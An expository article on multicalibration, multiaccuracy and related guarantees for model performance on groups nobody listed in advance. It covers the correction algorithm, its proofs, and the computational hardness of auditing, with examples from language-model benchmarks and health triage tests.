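# Guaranteeing model behaviour for groups nobody listed in advance: multicalibration, slice discovery and their limits

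## Background: average performance, group performance and unanticipated groups

A machine-learning model can perform well on average but badly for some of the people who use it. Developers usually look for such failures by listing groups in advance, for example by sex, race or language, and measuring the model's performance on each. Multicalibration and slice discovery are two approaches to the groups that nobody listed. Multicalibration guarantees mathematically that a model's probability estimates stay accurate on every group that a chosen family of computations can identify. Slice discovery searches a model's errors for groups on which the model does unusually badly, but offers no such guarantee. Researchers developed both mainly for models that predict or classify, and now also apply them to language models.

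*Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense, illustrates how much an average can leave out. More than 350 researchers built it by hand, and one part asks models the same 103 four-option questions in 131 language varieties. Some proprietary models average over 90% across languages, but the best of them scores 68 points lower in its worst language than in its best. The highest score any tested model reached in English was 100%. In four languages spoken in Nigeria, the highest scores were 66% (Urhobo), 60% (Isoko), 37% (Idoma) and 33% (Ekpeye). Guessing would yield 25%.

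This hardly changes the average, because one language among 131 carries less than 1% of the weight. A fall from 100% to 33% in Ekpeye lowers the average by half a point. With about a hundred questions per language, chance could move a score by about nine points either way, far too little to explain the gap. The kind of question also matters. On a separate set of two-option questions, most of which native speakers wrote directly in their own languages, the best score in Isoko was 96%. The two sets differ in difficulty and format, so the comparison is rough, but the failing group may well be narrower than "people who write in Isoko".

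### Predictors, calibration and groups

A predictor is a function p that gives each input x an estimated probability p(x) of some outcome, such as a borrower repaying a loan or a chatbot giving a wrong answer. It is calibrated if, among the inputs given probability v, the outcome occurs a fraction v of the time. In symbols, Pr[y = 1 | p(x) = v] = v for every value v that p takes, where y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 otherwise.

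Suppose a predictor estimates the chance that a chatbot's answer is wrong, and 1,000 prompts get the score 0.2. If 200 of the answers turn out to be wrong, the predictor is calibrated at that score. Now suppose that 900 of the prompts come from fluent writers of English, who get 135 wrong answers (15%), and 100 come from less fluent writers, who get 65 (65%). The predictor is still calibrated at 0.2 because the total is still 200, but the less fluent writers face more than three times the stated risk. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a confidence score that is right overall can be too high for academic citations and too low for the capitals of US states.

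A group is a set of inputs defined by a yes/no function c, where c(x) = 1 if the input x is in the group and c(x) = 0 if it is not. Inputs can be users, prompts, contexts or tasks. Groups can overlap, since one prompt can be both a mathematics question and a question from a less fluent writer. A group class is the collection of groups that a guarantee covers. Group mass, written γ, is the fraction of the data distribution that falls in a group. If 300 of every 10,000 prompts come from less fluent writers, that group has a mass of 0.03.

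Scores can be calibrated within a named group and still harm some of its members. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which introduced multicalibration, considers an algorithm that scores every member of a disadvantaged community at the community's average repayment rate. The scores are perfectly calibrated for the community, but its reliable borrowers, a group nobody had listed, are denied loans.

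### Why a longer list does not solve the problem

One obstacle is the number of possible groups. A group can require, exclude or ignore each yes/no attribute, so k attributes define 3^k groups. Ten attributes give 59,049 groups and twenty give about 3.5 billion, while the amount of data stays the same. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) note that most audits examine one identity at a time. They audited 13 open language models with 10,000 invented Indian personas that varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, caste and religion. Pairs of attribute values alone gave them 738 groups of at least 50 personas. Even with only six attributes, the main sample had too little data to detect an interaction between caste and class. A further experiment, which changed a persona's identity and kept the rest fixed, found this interaction in 12 of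 the 13 models.

Counting combinations also requires that someone has recorded the right attributes. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, produced English versions of real Chinese prompts at controlled levels of fluency and tested 34 open-weight models on a sample of 5,000. Less fluent prompts got worse answers. A one-point rise in a single aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality on a five-point scale. These effects are individually small, and the language model that graded the answers agreed only moderately with people. An audit based on users' account details would miss people who write less fluent prompts, even though anyone who reads the prompts can see this group.

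Sometimes even a person looking at the failing group cannot say what its members have in common. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports several groups, found by an automated search, whose descriptions are at least partly "unknown", such as "males, unknown". One group is described only as "unknown". For that group, the model had an accuracy of 0.88 and a sensitivity of 0.22, meaning it was right about most cases but missed nearly four in five of the positive ones.

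An auditor working from a list of groups can also look in the wrong place. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on written cases and varied the patient's race and sex, which are among the first characteristics an auditor would consider. Neither had a significant effect, although the results are compatible with a difference in missed urgency between Black and white patients from about −8 to +14 percentage points. The clearest danger was that the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to the emergency department, in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. It never made that mistake in 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the tool fails where the danger depends on how an illness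 is progressing.

That group is only a plausible guess, because the 64 responses cover just two conditions and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) also criticizes the test for forcing the tool to choose one of four letters and banning clarifying questions.

### Why no method can cover every subset

Even the best possible predictor can fail a guarantee that covers every subset of the inputs, so demanding one does not solve the problem of lists that are too short. Suppose that each of 1,000 prompts has exactly a 30% chance of a wrong answer, and that the predictor gives each a score of 0.3. No predictor could do better, but about 300 answers will still be wrong. An auditor who waits for the outcomes can collect those prompts into a set where the predictor estimated an error rate of 30% and the actual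 rate was 100%.

When an auditor picks a set after the outcomes are known, the outcomes alone cannot show whether its members were unlucky or the learning algorithm neglected them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecast that gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B, as expected. The mayor of A complains that the forecast was unfair to A's sunny days, which were just as sunny as B's, but nobody could have distinguished those days from A's rainy ones in advance.

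The guarantee could instead concern only the true probabilities, ignoring the randomness in individual outcomes. Let p\*(x) be the true probability of the outcome given all the information available to the predictor. Suppose that p is right on average, to within α, on every subset of mass at least γ. On the set of inputs where p\*(x) exceeds p(x) by more than α, p is too low by more than α on average, so the set must have mass below γ. The same reasoning applies to the inputs where p is too high by more than α. So p is within α of the true probability on all but a fraction 2γ of the distribution.

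This is why Hébert-Johnson and colleagues write that protecting every subpopulation "would essentially require perfect predictions". A small labelled sample cannot supply them, because most prompts appear in it at most once, and a single right or wrong answer is very weak evidence of whether the chance of error was 0.3 or 0.6.

Statisticians have proved a matching result for prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true value with a stated probability. For example, a doctor might tell a patient, with 95% confidence, to expect a fall in blood pressure of 10 to 15 mmHg. A family of methods called conformal prediction produces intervals that contain the true value for 95% of patients on average, without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*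 that such intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older patients to keep the average at 95%.

Each patient would prefer 95% coverage for people with exactly their own characteristics. Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that any method guaranteeing this for all distributions must produce intervals of infinite expected length, except at characteristics that recur with positive probability. This is because, without assumptions, outcomes for one set of characteristics might differ abruptly from outcomes for all similar sets, and no finite sample can rule this out. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes later proofs of similar results for estimates of a conditional mean or median.

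Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage on every subset that contains at least a tenth of the patients. A crude way to meet it is to use intervals that miss only 0.5% of patients overall. Even if all the misses fall within one tenth of the patients, the miss rate there is 5%. Such intervals are very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method does essentially better. Guaranteeing coverage for all groups of a given size at once is therefore difficult even without tiny groups.

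They avoid this problem by restricting the collection of subsets. They measure the collection's complexity by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the subsets can divide in every possible way. Useful intervals become possible when this number is small compared with the number of examples in the smallest group covered. But if the collection is rich enough, the crude method is still about as good as any other.

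### Groups that a computation could have found

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also restrict the subsets, using a computational criterion. In their view, a learning algorithm can be expected to be calibrated on every group it could have identified efficiently from the data, but only on those groups. The group class therefore consists of all sufficiently large groups whose membership some function in a chosen family can compute from the input. The family might be combinations of four attributes, decision trees of limited depth or small logical circuits. With twenty yes/no attributes, combinations of up to four already define 87,440 groups, and nobody has to list them. Multicalibration requires approximate calibration on every group in the class at once.

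This deals with the auditor who relies on hindsight. "Prompts that the model got wrong" is a description of outcomes, and a function in the class has only the prompt to work with. If a small decision tree can pick out a badly served group from the prompts alone, then the learning algorithm had the means to find that group, and bad luck is a poor excuse. (In a small sample, a rich family of functions may still match the wrong answers by accident. That is one reason why the guarantee needs enough data.)

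A richer family gives a stronger guarantee. At the extreme, the class of all polynomial-size circuits would cover every group that an efficient computation can recognise, whether or not the group is related to race, sex or another sensitive attribute. Even then, the predictions are calibrated only to the labels, which may be biased. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address errors that arise while an algorithm learns from data, and leave aside biases in the data. If doctors have underdiagnosed an illness in some group, a predictor calibrated to their diagnoses will underestimate how common the illness is in that group.

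### Three ways for a population to be unanticipated

How useful the guarantee is for a group nobody anticipated depends on how that group relates to the class of groups the guarantee covers and to the data.

A group that nobody named may still belong to the class of groups used to define the guarantee. Suppose that a predictor fails for older users who ask about drug doses on a phone at night. No auditor would have listed this group, but four attributes define it. If the class contains all combinations of four attributes and the group meets the minimum mass, the guarantee covers it just as it would if someone had named it.

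A population may also be present in the data, but the class of group functions may be unable to express it. For example, functions that take only a user's age and country as input cannot pick out less fluent writers of English. If the functions also take the text of the prompt, the class may include this group. There is no direct guarantee for a population outside the class, though its errors may shrink if it overlaps with groups in the class. Developers can add features or allow more complex functions, but this requires more data and computation.

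The hardest case is a population that is missing from the data. *Global PIQA* includes no indigenous languages of the Americas, and its entries for Peru and Mexico are varieties of Spanish. A programmer could write a simple function that recognises Quechua, so the class of groups may well include Quechua speakers. But their mass in the data is zero, and a model could fail every question in Quechua without changing any benchmark score. A larger class would not help. A guarantee for Quechua speakers requires new data, or an assumption that ties the model's behaviour in Quechua to its behaviour in tested languages.

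## Multicalibration: the definition and the correction algorithm

Multicalibration gives a guarantee for groups that the class can express and that are common enough in the data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state this guarantee using an error tolerance α and a minimum mass γ, below which a group gets no guarantee. They also give an algorithm that corrects any predictor until the guarantee holds.

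### The definition

Take a group c from the class and a score v. The inputs in c that receive the score v form a cell. A predictor p is α-calibrated on c if, in every cell of c, the average true probability is within α of the score:

|E[p\*(x) | c(x) = 1, p(x) = v] − v| ≤ α.

α-calibration allows up to a fraction α of the group's members to be left out of the calculation, because some scores may go to too few people to estimate their average risk from any realistic sample. A predictor is α-multicalibrated if it is α-calibrated on every group in the class with a mass of at least γ. Nobody observes the true probabilities p\*, but in a large cell the average outcome is close to the average true probability, so an auditor can compare the scores with outcomes instead.

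Suppose a predictor estimates the chance that a chatbot's response causes harm. Users are new or experienced, they ask about code or medicine, and the four combinations are equally common. The true harm rates are:

| | Code | Medicine | Both topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Experienced users | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| All users | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The predictor gives every prompt a score of 0.20. It is perfectly calibrated for new users, experienced users, code questions and medical questions, so an audit of these four groups would find nothing wrong, and the predictor is multicalibrated with zero error if the class contains only them. But the score is off by 0.10 for every combination of user type and question type, so the predictor fails at any tolerance well below 0.10 if the class also contains those combinations.

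The true probabilities satisfy the definition exactly, whatever the class, so the requirements for different groups never contradict one another. The requirements can conflict for other quantities, such as variance. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, give an example with two equally common inputs, one whose outcome is always 1 and one whose outcome is always 2. Each input has zero variance, so a predictor calibrated on each separately must give both a score of zero. But the two inputs then share a score, and their pooled outcomes have a variance of 1/4, so no variance predictor can be calibrated on each input and on the whole population. Noarov and Roth (2023), in *The Statistical Scope of Multicalibration*, prove that, under mild conditions, multicalibration is possible for exactly those continuous quantities that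 can be learned by minimising a loss function, including means, probabilities and quantiles. Variance qualifies only if the model also predicts the mean.

### How much a small group's errors count

Recent work often replaces the two numbers α and γ with a single error measure. For each group, it adds up the calibration gaps over all scores, weighting each gap by the mass of its cell:

error(c) = Σ_v Pr[c(x) = 1, p(x) = v] · |E[y | c(x) = 1, p(x) = v] − v|.

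The multicalibration error is the largest such sum over all groups in the class. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) and Lu and colleagues both use this measure, a group-weighted version of the standard expected calibration error.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure errors relative to the group, so an error of 0.10 counts as 0.10 whether the group is half the population or a fiftieth of it. The group-weighted measure divides by the whole population, so a group of mass μ can contribute at most μ, however large the predictor's error on it. In the example above, each combination of attributes has a mass of 0.25 and a gap of 0.10, so it contributes 0.025. A developer who set the limit on group-weighted error at 0.03 would accept the uncorrected predictor.

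The difference matters most for small groups. If the group-weighted error is at most ε, the average gap within a group of mass μ is at most ε/μ. With ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.02 for a group containing half the population and 0.5 for a group containing a fiftieth. For a group containing a hundredth, the limit is 1, which every predictor satisfies. Conversely, a predictor that is α-calibrated on a group of mass μ has a group-weighted error of at most 2αμ there. The group-weighted measure is convenient for theorems because it needs no minimum mass, but bounding the average gap within a particular group requires dividing the stated error by the group's mass.

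Noarov and Roth use a third version, which limits the average squared gap within a group of mass μ to at most α/μ. This limit again loosens as the group shrinks.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues chose relative errors because a predictor can spread its scores over many values, each given to very few people. If the definition compared each cell's total error with the size of the whole population, every cell of such a predictor would pass and the guarantee would be meaningless. The group-weighted measure instead prevents this by adding up the errors across cells.

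### The correction algorithm

The algorithm can start from an existing model or from a predictor that gives everyone a score of 0.5.

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width λ, usually about as wide as α. Treat scores in the same interval as the same score.
2. Go through the groups in the class and the intervals, looking at one cell at a time. Skip any cell that holds less than a fraction αλ of its group.
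3. Compare the average outcome in the cell with the average score.
4. If they differ by more than α, add the difference to every score in the cell, so that the average score matches the average outcome. Cut off any score that would go below 0 or above 1. This correction is one patch.
5. Repeat until no cell fails. Then replace the scores in each interval with their average.

There are only 1/λ intervals, so the cells skipped in step 2 hold at most a fraction α of any group, which is the fraction the definition exempts. Checking every group takes time proportional to the size of the class, so a large class needs a faster way to find a failing cell.

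Because groups overlap, a patch for one group can spoil the calibration of another and increase the number of failing cells. The proof that the procedure ends therefore uses the mean squared distance between the scores and the true probabilities instead of the number of failing cells.

Consider a cell of mass μ, and let d be the average of p\*(x) − p(x) within it. Adding d to every score changes the mean squared error in the cell from E[(p\* − p)²] to

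E[(p\* − p − d)²] = E[(p\* − p)²] − 2d·E[p\* − p] + d² = E[(p\* − p)²] − d²,

where the last step holds because E[p\* − p] is d itself. Cutting off scores at 0 and 1 can only bring them closer to the true probabilities. The algorithm patches a cell only when d is larger than α in size, so each patch lowers the squared error over the whole population by at least μα². This error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0. At most 1/(μα²) patches can therefore occur.

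The algorithm has to estimate d from data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow each estimate to be off by up to α/4 and show that each patch still removes at least μα²/16, so the limit changes only by a constant factor.

### The size of the corrected predictor

The smallest cell that the algorithm can patch holds a fraction αλ of a group of mass γ. With λ = α, the cell has mass α²γ. Substituting this for μ gives at most 1/(α⁴γ) patches, up to a constant factor.

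This leads to Theorem 1 of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, which bounds the size of the final predictor, measured by the number of logic gates in a circuit that computes it. Suppose a circuit of size s can decide whether an input belongs to any given group in the class. To apply one patch, the predictor checks whether the input is in the group and whether its current score is in the right interval, and if both are true, it adds a stored number. Each patch therefore adds roughly s gates, and the whole predictor has size O(s/(α⁴γ)).

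This limit is the same for a million groups as for a hundred, provided that membership is equally easy to compute. It also doesn't depend on how complicated the true probabilities are. However, it rises quickly as the tolerance α shrinks. For α = 0.1 and a minimum mass γ of 0.05, 1/(α⁴γ) is 200,000, and halving α multiplies this by sixteen. These are worst-case figures, and an easy problem needs far fewer patches.

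### Four patches in the example

The predictor from the earlier example gives every prompt a score of 0.20. The class now includes the four combinations of attributes, and the tolerance is 0.05. Every score is 0.10 away from the true rate, so the squared error is 0.01.

The algorithm might start with new users who ask about code. Their average outcome is 0.30, so it raises their scores from 0.20 to 0.30. This cell has a mass of 0.25 and the gap was 0.10, so the squared error falls by 0.25 × 0.10² = 0.0025. Three similar patches correct the other combinations and bring the squared error to zero. Each patch at this tolerance must remove at least 0.25 × 0.05² = 0.000625, so the general argument gives an upper bound of sixteen patches.

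Before the first patch, the predictor was calibrated for new users as a whole. Afterwards, the only new users who still have a score of 0.20 are those who ask about medicine, and their true rate is 0.10. The group "new users" now fails at the score 0.20, and patching it corrects the scores for medical questions from new users. The group "code questions" also fails, because the only code questions still at 0.20 come from experienced users. Once the algorithm has patched both groups, everyone left at 0.20 is an experienced user asking about medicine, and a patch for the whole population, if the class includes it, corrects their scores. One combination in the class would have been enough to expose all four errors, because the cells depend on the current scores as well as on the groups.

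### Why accuracy does not suffer

Every patch lowers the squared error. Only the final averaging within intervals can raise it, and a narrow grid keeps that increase small. Apart from this increase, a developer who starts from an existing model ends up with one that is at least as accurate by this measure. The true probabilities already satisfy multicalibration, so it never forces a predictor away from them, as many other fairness requirements can, such as equal false positive rates across groups.

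Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that, for any collection of predictors, there is a multicalibrated predictor whose squared error is at most 6α above that of the best one in the collection. This bound is weak on its own, because at α = 0.05 it allows an extra error of 0.3, while always predicting 0.5 gives a squared error of at most 0.25 relative to the true probabilities. A second result is more informative. If the algorithm also calibrates on the sets of inputs that the original model scored alike, the squared error falls by at least the average squared change in the scores, minus (4α + λ). So when multicalibration changes a model's scores a great deal, it makes them more accurate.

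The improvement can look small. In the example, the squared distance between scores and actual outcomes falls only from 0.16 to 0.15, because most of that distance comes from chance that no predictor could remove. The result also holds only on average. A patch that raises a cell from 0.20 to 0.30 makes the score less accurate for any member whose true risk is 0.10, if no group in the class separates that person from the rest.

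### Why reusing data needs care

If a developer uses the same labelled examples for every patch, the scores may reflect accidents of the sample after many rounds, because each patch depends on the data and the next set of cells depends on the patch. The algorithm makes the scores in each cell match the average outcome on these examples, but the scores may still be wrong for new users.

Standard statistical arguments work well for a long list of averages if the list is fixed before anyone looks at the data. Fixing the list of groups in advance does not fix the list of cells. Collecting a fresh sample for each patch would solve this problem but would require many labels.

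Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead restrict what the algorithm learns from the data. It submits a cell and the cell's current average score. If the score is close enough to the average outcome, the algorithm is told only that. Otherwise it receives an estimate of the average outcome with random noise added. The number of estimates is limited, because each one leads to a patch. The noise makes the procedure differentially private, meaning that no single example can influence the results much. Known theorems then imply that averages computed this way also hold for people outside the sample. This takes fewer labels than resampling, but more than estimating a list of averages fixed in advance.

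### Multiaccuracy

Multiaccuracy is a weaker and cheaper guarantee. It requires the predictor to be right on average in every group, without looking separately at each score:

|E[c(x)(y − p(x))]| ≤ α for every group c in the class.

This version of the formula measures errors against the whole population, whereas Hébert-Johnson and colleagues again measure them within each group. The correction algorithm becomes simpler because it patches whole groups. The smallest patch has mass γ instead of α²γ, and the limit on the number of patches drops from 1/(α⁴γ) to 1/(α²γ). For a tolerance α of 0.1 and a minimum mass γ of 0.05, the limit is 2,000 patches instead of 200,000. The groups are also fixed in advance, so reusing data causes much less trouble. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues point out in *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) that ordinary regression on the group functions already yields a multiaccurate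 predictor.

Multiaccuracy rules out a predictor that systematically overstates or understates the risk for some group in the class, but it allows scores to differ within a group when the true risks do not. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a group in which everyone's true probability is 1/2. A predictor that gives half of them a score of 1 and the other half a score of 0 is right on average, but every score is off by 1/2.

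One remedy is to require calibration over the whole population as well, a combination known as calibrated multiaccuracy. It would exclude that predictor if the group were the whole population, but errors in different groups can still cancel. Suppose new and experienced users are equally common, and half of each receive a score of 0.2 and half a score of 0.6:

| | Harm rate at score 0.2 | Harm rate at score 0.6 | Average score | Average harm rate |
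|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Experienced users | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All users | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The predictor is right on average for each group and calibrated overall, but it is off by 0.1 in all four cells. Multicalibration with a tolerance below 0.1 would rule it out.

Even so, adding overall calibration to multiaccuracy helps a surprising amount. In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) study yes/no guesses made from the scores. If the predictor is both multiaccurate and calibrated, guessing "yes" whenever the score exceeds 1/2 matches the outcomes at least as well as the best function in the class. With multiaccuracy alone, this can fail completely. They construct a case in which a function in the class has a correlation of 1/2 with the outcomes, on a scale from −1 to 1, while no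 transformation of the multiaccurate scores has any correlation with them. They conclude that calibrated multiaccuracy is often the better trade-off, since it is only slightly harder to achieve than multiaccuracy. For groups that nobody listed, though, it still allows the errors in the table.

### Low-degree and strict multicalibration

Gopalan and colleagues fill the gap between multiaccuracy and multicalibration with a series of intermediate guarantees. Degree-k multicalibration requires that

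|E[c(x) · p(x)^j · (y − p(x))]| ≤ α for every group c and every j from 0 to k − 1.

With k = 1, only j = 0 remains and the condition is multiaccuracy. Degree 2 adds a condition that multiplies each error by the score. For the new users in the last table, the errors are +0.1 at the score 0.2 and −0.1 at the score 0.6. They cancel when added, but multiplying them by the scores gives 0.02 and −0.06. Each cell has a mass of 0.25, so the weighted total is −0.01, and the predictor fails this condition if α is smaller than 0.01.

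What degree 2 rules out is overconfidence within a group. If the conditions hold exactly, then E[p·p\*] = E[p²] within each group, and so

0 ≤ E[(p\* − p)²] = E[(p\*)²] − 2E[p·p\*] + E[p²] = E[(p\*)²] − E[p²].

The averages of p and p\* also agree, so the scores vary no more within the group than the true probabilities do. If all members of a group face the same risk, the predictor must give them all the same score, so the group with scores of 0 and 1 is impossible.

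Degree 2 still misses some errors. Suppose a group receives the scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 equally often, and the outcomes occur at rates of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.65. The errors are 0.05, −0.10 and 0.05, which sum to zero both before and after they are multiplied by the scores. Degree 3 would detect them. Higher degrees come closer to multicalibration, which checks each score interval separately. Lower degrees are most attractive when an outcome has many possible values, because the number of examples full multicalibration needs grows exponentially with the number of values.

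The group-weighted error adds up the gaps for one group at a time, so predictions can be wrong for different groups at different scores without any group having a large total error. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines a stronger version, strict multicalibration, which takes the worst group at each score and then averages over the scores. One of the paper's examples has 100 scores and 100 groups, and each group consists of all the inputs at one score that have a positive outcome. At the score 0.50, for instance, the group is the half of the inputs with a positive outcome. Every group has a mass of at most 0.01 and a group-weighted error of at most 0.0025, but every score below 1 is wrong for some group, and the strict error is about 1/3. The original definition would also leave these groups out if γ were above 0.01.

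### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, reach multicalibration in a different way, by treating a predictor as a simulator. For each input x, the simulator tosses a biased coin that gives the outcome 1 with probability p(x). The predictor is good if nobody can tell the simulated outcomes from real ones.

Formally, let y be the real outcome for x and ỹ the simulated one. A test A examines an input and an outcome, perhaps together with information about the predictor, and answers 1 or 0. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a family of tests, with error ε, if every test A in the family satisfies

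|Pr[A(x, y; p) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ; p) = 1]| ≤ ε.

In the four-cell example, suppose the test outputs 1 when a new user asks about code and the response causes harm. The probability of this is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 with real outcomes and 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 with outcomes simulated from the score of 0.20. The difference of 0.025 is the mass of the cell times the calibration gap, the same number as in the group-weighted error.

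What a predictor has to withstand depends on how much the tests may use. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits predictions of five-year survival, with four levels of access:

- If the board sees only patients and outcomes, indistinguishability corresponds to multiaccuracy.
- If it also sees the score of each patient in the sample, indistinguishability corresponds to multicalibration.
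- With query access, the board can also ask for the scores of patients outside the sample, for example to check how the predictor treats similar cases.
- With code access, it can read the program itself.

The match at the second level works in both directions. Any cell gives a test of the kind just described. Conversely, a test can separate the real data from the simulated data only on inputs where a different outcome would change its result, because the two datasets differ only in their outcomes. For any given score, those inputs define groups that are about as easy to compute as the test. The match holds between closely related families of tests and groups, with some change in the error.

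The two upper levels rule out more, but they require much larger predictors. At the first two levels, a predictor of size O(s/ε²) is enough for tests of size s. If the tests may make q queries, the construction of Dwork and colleagues gives a predictor of size s·q^O(1/ε²). They also show that, under plausible assumptions in complexity theory, no construction can keep the size polynomial in both s and 1/ε. They argue from this that auditors of risk scores used in court should have the right to query the algorithm, because past predictions alone support only the weaker tests.

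A predictor can pass every efficient test and still give inaccurate scores. Suppose half of all prompts are certain to cause harm, the other half are certain not to, and no efficient computation can distinguish the two halves. A predictor that scores every prompt 0.5 then passes every efficient test at the first two levels, although each score is off by 0.5.

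## Searching for a group on which the model fails

Every patch in the correction algorithm needs an auditor, a procedure that finds a group and a score at which the predictions are wrong. Checking the groups one by one is infeasible for a rich class. Fifty yes/no attributes define 3^50 groups, or about 7 × 10^23, and a computer that checked a billion groups per second would need more than 20 million years to check them all once.

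Computation limits the search for a failing group more than data does. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) points out that the sample needed to estimate an average for each of 2^d groups grows only in proportion to d. A dataset of ordinary size can therefore contain clear evidence of a failing group, even when checking every candidate group would take too long.

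### Finding a failing group is a learning problem

Learning algorithms routinely search huge families of functions without trying each one, so an auditor can use one to look for groups on which a predictor fails. The auditor trains the algorithm on the predictor's residuals, y − p(x), instead of on the outcomes. Nothing about the input helps to predict residuals that are pure chance, but if the predictor underestimates the risk for some group, membership in that group predicts positive residuals.

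The search requires an algorithm called a weak agnostic learner. Let c(x) be +1 for members of a group and −1 for everyone else, and let each example have a label between −1 and 1. Whenever some group in the class has a correlation E[c(x) · label] above ρ, the learner must return a function h, also with values between −1 and 1, whose correlation with the labels is above τ. The learner is "weak" because τ can be much smaller than ρ, and "agnostic" because it requires no assumptions about how the labels arise. The function h does not have to correspond to a group in the class.

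Hébert-Johnson and colleagues turn such a learner into an auditor that works on one score interval at a time:

1. Check that the predictor is calibrated in this interval for the population as a whole, and shift the scores if it is not.
2. Label each input in the interval with its residual and every other input with 0.
3. Run the learner on these labels, and again with their signs reversed.
4. If it returns a function h that correlates with the labels, move the scores in the interval a small step in the direction of h.

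A true weak agnostic learner cannot miss a large enough violation. Suppose the average outcome in a cell of mass μ exceeds the score by d. The cell's members contribute μd to the correlation. The residuals in the whole interval average to zero after step 1, so the non-members' residuals must contribute −μd in total, and multiplying them by c(x) = −1 gives another +μd. The group's correlation with the labels is therefore 2μd, and if that exceeds ρ, the learner must return a hypothesis.

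What it returns is useful even if it matches no group in the class. Adding τh to the scores in the interval lowers the squared error by

E[(p\* − p)²] − E[(p\* − p − τh)²] = 2τE[h(p\* − p)] − τ²E[h²] ≥ 2τ² − τ² = τ².

By the same argument as for patches, at most 1/τ² such corrections can occur.

In the earlier example with four combinations of user type and topic, the uniform score of 0.20 is 0.10 too low for two combinations and 0.10 too high for the other two. The group "new users who ask about code" has a correlation of 2 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.05 with the residuals. A learner might instead return a function that is +1 on both underestimated combinations and −1 on the other two, which has a higher correlation of 0.10. Adding 0.10 times this function to the scores corrects all four combinations in one step, whereas patching them separately took four steps.

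However, the learner may have to detect very faint signals. The proof by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues requires a learner that works for ρ as small as α²λγ/2, where α is the tolerance, λ the width of the score intervals and γ the minimum group mass. With α = λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, this is 0.000025.

### A multicalibration algorithm is also a learner

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that no method can achieve multicalibration without solving this learning problem, because any multicalibration algorithm can be turned into a weak agnostic learner.

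Suppose some unknown group in the class has a correlation above ρ with a set of labels. If the group is very small, or the labels are mostly positive or mostly negative, a constant function correlates well enough with the labels. Otherwise, one can run the multicalibration algorithm with the labels as outcomes, on a scale from −1 to 1, and return the sign of each score.

This works because the labels within the unknown group are positive on average. A predictor calibrated on that group cannot give everyone in the group a score near zero, and wherever the predictor's scores are far from zero, calibration over the whole population ensures that their signs usually agree with the labels. The resulting learner achieves any τ up to the smaller of ρ − 2γ and ρ/4 − 4α. For ρ = 0.2 and α = γ = 0.01, this limit is 0.01, which is small but enough for a weak learner.

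The two problems are therefore equally hard, up to factors polynomial in 1/α and 1/γ. A fast learner for a class can be used to multicalibrate on it quickly, but if the class is hard to learn, multicalibrating on it is hard too.

### What no efficient auditor can do

Agnostic learning is hard even for simple classes. Kearns and colleagues proved a similar equivalence for auditing yes/no decisions, where the auditor looks for a group whose acceptance rate or false positive rate (the fraction of truly negative cases marked positive) differs from everyone else's. They conclude from known results about learning that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time auditor works on every distribution if the groups are combinations of yes/no attributes. The same holds for linear threshold functions, which add up weighted attributes and include everyone whose total passes a cutoff.

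Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, under cryptographic assumptions, every multicalibration algorithm needs time of at least about |C|^t in the worst case, where |C| is the number of groups and t is some positive constant. If the assumptions hold, no general method can have a running time that grows only with the logarithm of |C|.

Pseudorandom functions, from cryptography, show why this search can be hard. Anyone with the secret key can compute such a function quickly, but without the key no efficient algorithm can tell its outputs from coin tosses. Suppose such a function determines which prompts cause harm. A small circuit with the key built in can then recognise the group of harmful prompts, and a predictor that gives every prompt a score of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 on that group. But no efficient auditor can find the group, or anything correlated with it, from examples, because doing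 so would distinguish the function's outputs from coin tosses.

This limits the strongest form of the guarantee, which covers every group that a polynomial-size circuit can recognise. A predictor that meets this guarantee exists, but under the cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can find one for every distribution.

These results concern the worst case, and real data rarely contain a secret key. Kearns and colleagues stress that their equivalence holds for each distribution separately, so a learning algorithm that succeeds on a particular dataset can also audit that dataset. Practitioners therefore use ordinary methods, such as regression, boosting or neural networks, as heuristic auditors.

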